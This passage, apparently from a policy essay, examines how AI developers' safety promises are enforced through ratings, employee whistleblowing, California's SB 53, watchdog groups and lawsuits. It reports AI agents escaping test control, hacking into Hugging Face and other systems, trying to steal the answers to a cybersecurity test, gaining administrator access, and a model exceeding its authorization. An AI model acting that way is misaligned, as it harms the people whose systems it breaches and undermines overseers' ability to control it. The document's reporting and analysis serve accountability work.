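The record so far is mixed. In July 2025, SaferAI published an earlier round of ratings using its 65 criteria, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic fell far short of strong practice. xAI revised its framework in August, and Google DeepMind revised its own in September. Stelling and colleagues found that both revisions weakened or blurred some commitments. xAI dropped its promise of outside testing of its safeguards, and Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

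A company that badly wanted a higher score would not have removed details that earned it points. The ratings may still have had some effect, since the companies might have weakened their frameworks further without the ratings. Google DeepMind's new version also covered more kinds of risk.

Meta looks more like a company responding to criticism. Its score in the Future of Life Institute's index rose from 1.10 in December 2025 to 1.32 in July 2026, making it the only company to improve among the eight graded in both editions. The experts credited it with a fuller framework and a more serious attitude to the risks of advanced AI. However, they noticed the change in attitude after a reshuffle of Meta's leadership, and the institute notes that Meta and four other developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The criticism, the reshuffle or the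 deadlines could explain the improvement.

Researchers could separate the effect of ratings from the effect of law by studying practices that raters score but no law requires. If low-rated companies improved more on those practices than on similar unscored ones, the ratings would be a likely reason. If they improved only where a statute applied, the law would be the main cause.

xAI went the other way. Its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and it stopped answering the survey. The experts had serious reasons for the low grade, including reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of minors. A company that has decided not to compete on safety may see little point in cooperating with a rater, and its silence leaves the rater with less information about a company that may need the most scrutiny.

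### Independence and influence

A developer can dismiss a bad grade more easily if the rater looks biased. The Future of Life Institute advocates for AI regulation and launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign in February 2026. Its index gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with that policy. The index also gives credit for answering the institute's own survey.

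The Future of Life Institute leaves the grading to outside experts who volunteer their time. It chose them partly for their lack of conflicts of interest. They include professors of computer science, a former research director of the British government's AI safety institute, and the president of Encode, a youth organization that advocates AI regulation. People with strong views on AI risk can still grade fairly, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade.

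SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest, which it discloses. It helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and then ranked that framework third of the 12. The score may be fair, since an organization that knows what good risk management requires should be able to help a company write a good framework. SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so skeptics can compare G42's marks with its competitors' instead of relying on SaferAI's impartiality.

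A rater paid by developers might get better access to their records, but it would have reason to avoid offending them. METR's work at OpenAI showed that relying on a company's cooperation can influence an evaluator even when the company pays no fee. A rater that uses public documents avoids this pressure but sees much less.

Even an accurate and independent rating has no effect unless people act on it. The Future of Life Institute says it wants its ratings to create "reputational pressure", and the press has covered them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments, which the grades alone would not have shown. A Reuters report on the previous edition appeared in general newspapers, for example as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Despite this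 publicity, a business choosing an AI supplier may care more about price and performance than about a C for safety.

Activists may use ratings more than customers do. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's study of the Corporate Accountability Index, which scores technology companies on respect for users' rights. Kogen examined the rater's internal documents and interviewed people at companies and civil society groups. She found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information that they could adapt to their campaigns.

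Employees and officials can also use a rating. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies are most likely to respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. A skilled researcher with several job offers can turn down a company rated F without losing much, while a hospital that has built its systems around that company's model may have to keep using it.

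## Employees as enforcers

A developer's own researchers see test results before anyone edits them, and some helped choose the wording of its safety framework, whereas a rater has to judge the developer mostly by what it publishes. The researchers come closer than customers, investors or raters to the kind of partner that braiding theory assumes.

Suppose a framework promises "appropriate safeguards", and the team that drafted it agreed that the safeguards should stop at least 95 of every 100 attempts to get around them. If the company releases a model whose safeguards stop only 80, the team knows that it missed the standard, while outsiders have only the word "appropriate" to judge by. Staff are therefore more likely than outsiders to see a lapse (*s*) and to agree that it was one (*a*). They also deal with the company every day, so they can tell a single shortcut from a pattern of them.

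Senior researchers are hard to replace as well. Fortune (2026) reported that three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, were returning to OpenAI, and that one of OpenAI's top executives announced the news. Companies don't usually have top executives announce the hiring of people they could easily do without. But most employees have far less bargaining power than a start-up's founders.

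### Objecting, disclosing and leaving

Staff can object inside the company, tell somebody outside, or quit. An objection can come before a release, when the company can still fix the safeguards. Managers may ignore it, though they have more reason to listen if they think the employee might otherwise go public or leave. But the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives a company of its best internal critics.

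When a researcher reveals that their company cut a test short, any penalty comes from customers and regulators, who can now act on something they could not have seen for themselves. A resignation directly deprives the company of the person's work, and a public resignation can also disclose the reason.

In the invented example, a developer could gain $400 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready. Losing the researchers who object would cost it $600 million in delayed work. They have a 90% chance of noticing the lapse and, if they notice, an 80% chance of agreeing it was a breach. If they were then certain to leave, the expected loss would be $432 million, and the developer would keep its promise. If they left only half the time, the expected loss would be $216 million, and the developer would release the model early. The developer would keep its promise only if researchers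 who agreed there was a breach were at least 93% likely to leave.

Employees have financial reasons not to act. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, and an early release may raise the value of those shares, so an employee who prevents one may lose money. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without its cooperation, so the company can put pressure on former employees who still own them. It has less power to do this once the shares trade publicly.

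Confidentiality agreements mainly deter disclosure. An employee who wants to warn the public about weak safeguards may have to describe test results that the company can legitimately keep secret. If the agreement covers almost everything, there is little the employee can safely say.

Leaving accomplishes less if competitors behave the same way. A researcher who quits over a weakened promise and joins a competitor that has weakened the same promise has hurt one developer and helped another, without making either more careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem for companies considering slowing down.

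Automation could reduce the cost of losing staff. If AI systems took over half the work of the researchers who left in the example, the developer would lose $300 million instead of $600 million. Even if every objector were certain to resign, the expected loss would be only $216 million. Fewer people would also be able to notice a lapse, and the company could more easily identify whoever disclosed it. But the few people who still supervised the automated research might become harder to replace.

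### From the 2023 letter to the equity dispute

The most powerful use of staff leverage so far was to demand a fired chief executive's return, not to enforce a safety promise. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

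The staff had reasonable complaints, since the board had explained very little. But the board was responsible for holding OpenAI to its mission, and the employees overruled it. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended that deal. Nearly all the employees agreed, another employer was ready to hire them all, and their demand served their financial interests. Staff who wanted to delay a profitable release would be acting against their financial interests, and might also lack the other two advantages.

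In 2024 OpenAI mostly put pressure on its employees, rather than the reverse. It fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the company told him it had fired him, instead of just warning him, because of a memo he wrote about its poor security.

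A dispute over departing employees soon attracted much more attention. OpenAI had asked them to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press reported on the terms, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

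This was a quick success for informal enforcement, but it had advantages that a safety dispute usually lacks. The agreements were written documents that reporters could read, and most readers could immediately see what was wrong with them. Nobody had to decide how much testing is enough. OpenAI also had far less to lose by giving way than it would by delaying a model.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their description of themselves as "among the few people" who could hold the companies accountable to the public. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information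 about risks after other processes had failed. Existing law did not satisfy them because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower statutes protect people who report violations of the law, and the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

Other employees simply left. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone within a few months. They included Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic and said safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products." The departures do not seem to have hurt OpenAI's ability to raise money, since in March 2025 it secured a funding round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank. Employees who leave one at a time, over months and for different reasons, threaten a company much less than 700 who promise to leave together.

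Former employees can still explain what a vague promise was supposed to mean. Fortune reported that when OpenAI tried to escape its nonprofit parent's control in 2025, a group of its former employees signed an open letter and filed a court brief accusing it of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company. Unlike an outsider making the same legal argument, they could describe what the company had told its recruits.

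### Pacing the Frontier and a public resignation

Employees can partly overcome the problem of similar competitors by acting together across companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that in early 2026 nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged both to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how customers may use their models. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating for the work that Anthropic had refused. A joint letter makes it harder for either company to argue that its employees would have no objections if they worked at the other.

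A larger statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. In it, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number of signatories had passed 1,200 by the next day.

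The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of OpenAI's research leaders, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, so the letter was not a revolt against management. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a separate statement in which OpenAI supported work on such tools. The signatories accused nobody of breaking a promise and did not threaten to quit. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge helps employees act as enforcers, because they are more likely to raise a concern when they know their colleagues share it. But the letter contains no standard that anyone could hold a particular developer to.

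In September, one employee had a more visible effect. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules. Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI pledged to do so and paused training of its most capable models. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

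Coxon's letter may have helped prompt the pledges, but so may companies' disclosures that month of new cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems. Anthropic could certainly have managed without one pre-training researcher, so any pressure the resignation created came from the people who heard about it. Reuters described his concern as AI escaping human control, a danger that every frontier developer shares, so the pressure fell more on the whole industry than on any one company over its record of keeping its word.

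### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Forlini (2026) gives the fullest account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

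When the dismissals became public on October 1, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publicly specify the violations or connect the dismissals with METR.

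The three gave their own version in a four-page letter on October 8 and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor, and according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

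They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject in September. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI could have had a good reason to act. Its agents' transcripts may contain security details that would help an attacker, and a company cannot let each employee decide what to share. Even someone authorized to talk to an evaluator can disclose too much. But because OpenAI did not say what Korbak disclosed, outsiders cannot tell whether he ignored a reasonable rule or the company punished him for candor. His former colleagues may not be able to tell either, and employees who have to guess which documents are off limits will probably say less than they would under a strict rule that made this clear.

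This also affects evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them which records exist. If OpenAI's next point of contact answers only the questions METR thinks to ask, METR will learn less, even under an identical agreement. An independent reviewer could have read the evidence and published a short finding on whether the three broke a clear rule, without revealing the information.

The dismissals did bring some political pressure. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

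### How often employees expose fraud

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how much to expect from employees. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines cases that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It attributes about 17% of detections to employees, compared with 10% to auditors and 7% to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees were therefore among the most important detectors, although others found most of the frauds.

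Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. In about 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, they alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

Financial rewards made a large difference in whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, a federal law lets employees sue on the government's behalf over false bills and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed about 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. SB 53 offers no such reward, and its penalties are too small to fund a generous one. Even a 30% share of the $1 million maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity that Kokotajlo risked.

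An inadequate safeguard is harder to recognize than a false invoice, which probably makes whistleblowing less likely in AI than in fraud cases. But many AI safety researchers took their jobs because they worry about the technology, and some have shown that they will give up money to speak. The rate for fraud is a good reason not to rely on employees alone, but it can't be used to predict how often AI staff will report a broken commitment.

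### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) removes part of the obstacle that the 2024 signatories faced. A large developer now breaks the law when it fails to follow its own framework, so an employee who reports such a failure is reporting a violation. The bill also protects some reports of danger that involve no violation.

Its special protections apply to a "covered employee", meaning one who is "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." A researcher who tests models for help with biological weapons would qualify. An engineer who sees a colleague copying model weights to an insecure server probably would not. The definition does not mention contractors or unpaid advisers. Coverage should not depend on job title alone, but a reorganization could make it unclear who is covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI split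 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes how the company moved that team's biology and cybersecurity work into the groups that build its systems. Someone who now does that work one day a week might have to argue about whether they are "responsible" for it.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter, or evidence that a catastrophic risk has put the public in "specific and substantial danger". The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists, customers and outside evaluators are not on the list. On the reported facts, Korbak's conversations with METR would not by themselves give him a claim under this section, even if OpenAI fired him for them. He would also need to have raised a protected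 concern with someone on the list.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must provide monthly updates on its investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses every quarter, except any who are accused in the report. Employees can therefore raise objections inside the company even if their manager doesn't want to hear them.

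An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that has documented an employee's breach of its information rules may be able to prove this. The rule still helps employees, because motives are hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and they note that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation. Under SB 53, a judge can also grant temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered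 employees into silence.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The change in wording supports part of this criticism. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill protected "an employee" who reported that a developer's activities posed a "critical risk". The final act limits the special protection to covered employees and requires the danger to be specific and substantial.

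The final text is broader in another respect, though, because it protects reports of any violation of the transparency chapter, including a failure to follow the framework, while the earlier version protected reports of false or misleading statements about critical risk. Employees outside the covered group also keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of the act. The engineer who saw the weights being copied could therefore report a breach of the framework under the general law, but would lack the guaranteed anonymous channel and the protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

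### Reporting a breach of a vague clause

To report outside the anonymous channel, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or a violation. It is an open question how demanding this standard is when a commitment is hedged, and the answers here are inferences from the text.

The employee does not have to prove that the developer broke its promise, because a reasonable belief is enough even if it turns out to be wrong. This standard is much easier to meet than the attorney general's burden in a penalty case, and it suits a situation where an insider has part of the evidence and the state could demand the rest.

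OpenAI promises "robust and effective safeguards" for models that cross its High threshold. An employee who knew that the company had released such a model with no safeguards would clearly have reasonable cause. So would an employee who had seen both a test report showing that the safeguards fell short of the company's internal target and an order to release the model anyway. The target gives "robust and effective" a nearly numerical meaning. An employee who thought the safeguards should have been stronger, but had no document or agreed practice to compare them with, would have a much weaker case.

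A developer's usual defense, that the wording is vague, may even help the employee. OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a clause has two reasonable readings, an employee who relies on the stricter one can plausibly claim reasonable cause, although the company might still successfully argue that it didn't violate the clause. The employee could also report a misleading public statement. If the company announced that its safeguards met the framework while its own testers had concluded the opposite, the attorney general could begin by comparing the announcement with the testers' findings instead of deciding what "robust" means.

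Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor or other agencies, and must publish an annual summary without identifying details from 2027. Protected reporting therefore helps the state much more than it helps customers or journalists. It could still strengthen informal enforcement if a report led to a public lawsuit, or if managers corrected a problem because they knew an employee could safely report it.

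A developer can limit even this by changing who makes the judgment. If a framework promises safeguards that "the company considers appropriate", an employee would need evidence that the company did not consider its safeguards appropriate, such as an executive's message saying so. If the framework says only that the company "may" use a particular test, skipping the test breaks no promise, and the employee would have to show a specific and substantial danger instead.

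## Watchdogs, the press and the route to court

A protected employee can report a broken safety promise to the attorney general, but customers and voters may never hear about it. Watchdog groups publicly compare a developer's conduct with its published promises, and reporters spread what they find. Customers, legislators or prosecutors may then respond in ways that cost the developer money or limit its freedom.

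Any of these steps can fail. Suppose a watchdog has an 80% chance of noticing that a required document is missing, the press has a 75% chance of covering the story, and there is a 50% chance that somebody with power responds. The developer then faces a 30% chance of punishment. In the invented example, where punishment would cost the developer $900 million, the expected loss is $270 million, which is less than the $400 million gain. If the lapse happened inside the company and the watchdog had only a 20% chance of noticing it, the expected loss would fall to about $68 million.

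Some of the best evidence that publicity can change corporate conduct comes from Russia. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied companies that had abused their shareholders between 1999 and 2002. The investment fund Hermitage owned shares in some of them and lobbied British and American newspapers to write about the abuses. Companies that received more of this coverage were more likely to reverse the abuses.

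To rule out the possibility that newspapers preferred cases that companies were going to reverse anyway, the economists used the fund's holdings at the start of the period, which helped predict which companies it would publicize. The effect remained. Coverage seemed to work partly by hurting the companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing regulators to act.

Hermitage could justify a long campaign because it stood to profit if a company backed down, an advantage most AI watchdogs lack. Its readers also included investors who might be the next victims. An AI watchdog that finds a weak safeguard against biological weapons has to interest people who have not yet lost anything.

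### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that Gallagher writes for, has made the most detailed public allegation under SB 53. It concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026. The company designates this document as the framework California requires and as a public summary of the one it needs under the European code of practice.

The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sorts models into numbered risk tiers. A model belongs in Tier 2 for loss of control, for example, if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning.

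In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing three models without assigning them tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the models' system cards, in which OpenAI describes its safety tests, did not mention the tiers.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer framework explains how those practices align with regulations. OpenAI had drawn the same distinction when it announced the newer framework, writing that the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

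The older ratings can reasonably substitute for some of the missing tiers. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The newer framework describes Tier 3 for cyber offense in almost the same terms, so an informed reader could work out the missing tier. In other categories, the older ratings match the new tiers less closely.

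| Risk | Tiers in the newer framework | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Close, since Critical resembles Tier 3 |
| CBRN weapons | Three | Close for biology and chemistry, since High resembles Tier 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly exploratory | Partial, through a category for AI that improves itself |

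The omission therefore matters most for loss of control, which was also the Midas Project's main complaint. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitors. It also includes outside evaluations by the British government's AI institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. But readers would have to judge from dozens of pages of results how dangerous the model was. If OpenAI had assigned a tier, it would have stated its own judgment, which outsiders could have compared with its safeguards and with the next model's rating.

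The allegation seems to rest on a precise clause, because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. As Forlini describes the framework, the company will assign each new model a tier in every category. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company says it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and warns that most of the loss-of-control scheme may change substantially. But it also states, without such qualifications, that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

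It is easy to verify that the tier is missing, but OpenAI's duty to publish one is open to dispute. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. In that case it might have followed this part of its framework, and the dispute would be about SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. If it assigned no tiers, it would have to explain why rating Astra for loss of control was inappropriate or impracticable weeks after its agents had escaped from a test. The hedged wording leaves room for that argument, though it would be an awkward one to make.

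The allegation doesn't appear to have changed OpenAI's reporting much. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still follows the categories of the Preparedness Framework.

### Publicity and hedged promises

The Midas Project's earlier allegation, made in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned wording that OpenAI itself called ambiguous. OpenAI said the model lacked long-range autonomy, relying on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an older and less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

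The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). By late November the office had announced no separate case over either allegation. Prosecutors often keep investigations secret for good reasons, but their silence leaves customers and reporters without an official view of what the disputed words mean.

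The nearest thing to a success on a hedged standard came at the end of September, when OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The decision came two weeks after the Midas Project's second allegation and in the same month that California announced an investigation, but the timing doesn't prove that publicity caused it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions.

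No campaign has clearly enforced a purely hedged safety commitment. The Russian companies had committed abuses that investors could recognize, and OpenAI backed down over its former employees' equity after the publication of contract terms that most readers found unfair. In both cases, the press could show people what was wrong without first settling a technical argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

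The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was just as easy to explain. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. California says about 700 agents were involved and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face found signs that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's account if OpenAI meant its own customers' data.

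Press coverage quickly reached state attorneys general. On August 4, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter that linked to articles by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. The web address of the Reuters article refers to sources who said OpenAI had not noticed for a week. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30.

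On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

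SB 53 does not appear in the complaint's title or opening paragraphs. The state has at least two likely reasons for relying on other laws, though these are inferences. A California official had already said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI's framework also applies mainly to models deployed externally and covers internal use only "in some cases", so a test that went wrong may not have breached the framework. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the state can treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice.

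California accuses OpenAI of leaving out or removing safeguards during experiments with models it knew were dangerous. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

The state also says OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it attributes to the company. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state's list also includes attacks on websites, databases of widely used code and a foreign government's health records. In one case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

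California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more, since it might delay every later release.

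According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter, accusing OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". The court had not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

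Pusateri's complaint has some basis. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) cites METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompt instructions to restrain them. If this is the industry's custom, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But the custom may itself be inadequate, and it doesn't excuse a company for overstating its controls to the public.

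### How a vague assurance can become deceptive

According to California's complaint, OpenAI had told the public that it used appropriate safeguards and tested its models under strict control, with constant oversight. A prosecutor who tried to enforce "appropriate safeguards" as a promise would have to prove which safeguards it required. Under deception law, the test is whether the words were likely to mislead people, given the facts. The state can argue that a company that hears about a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim doesn't have constant oversight in any ordinary sense, without specifying how much monitoring the phrase requires.

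A company's internal records can let a judge compare what the company told the public with what its own experts believed, instead of choosing between rival outside experts. For example, California alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A judge with such records is in much the same position as an employee who knows the internal test target behind a vague clause.

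OpenAI could defend some of its statements as puffery, the legal term for a boast so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law, seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable as well. The suit includes both very general and very specific assurances. It concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, not the Hugging Face attack. Four of its ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

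PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes the assurances that Florida disputes. One is a statement on OpenAI's website that safety is "core to our mission", which a court could easily dismiss as puffery. Another is an advertisement telling parents that ChatGPT has "always-on" safety protections for teenagers, which a court could test by checking whether the protections were ever off. "Constant oversight" is closer to the advertisement, because a court could also check whether it was happening.

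Federal officials have similar powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law.

Deception law can punish a developer for misdescribing its safeguards, but it sets no minimum for how good they must be. A developer that admits its monitoring is poor has deceived nobody, so fear of these suits could lead companies to promise less, just as SB 53's penalties might. California's nuisance claim doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns the danger to the public and would apply even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety. For the same reason, a victory on nuisance alone would not show that vague promises are enforceable.

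So far, OpenAI has kept describing its safety practices in public. Two days after California sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company contains models in isolated test environments, monitors their behavior and blocks dangerous actions. These descriptions give customers a clearer idea of what to expect and prosecutors more statements to compare with the company's conduct after the next incident.

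California also negotiated promises directly with OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, Attorney General Bonta said the state had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions to California and Delaware in its *Update* (2026). The most important, in its view, is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

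This duty is hedged, since the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and directors could justify many decisions as serving that mission. But unlike a safety framework, it has identifiable promisees with lawyers and the power to investigate. Board minutes showing that directors approved a risky release to meet a revenue target would be strong evidence of a breach. A future case on this duty would be a better test of a vague safety promise than the nuisance claim.

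### Leaks, errors and dramatic incidents

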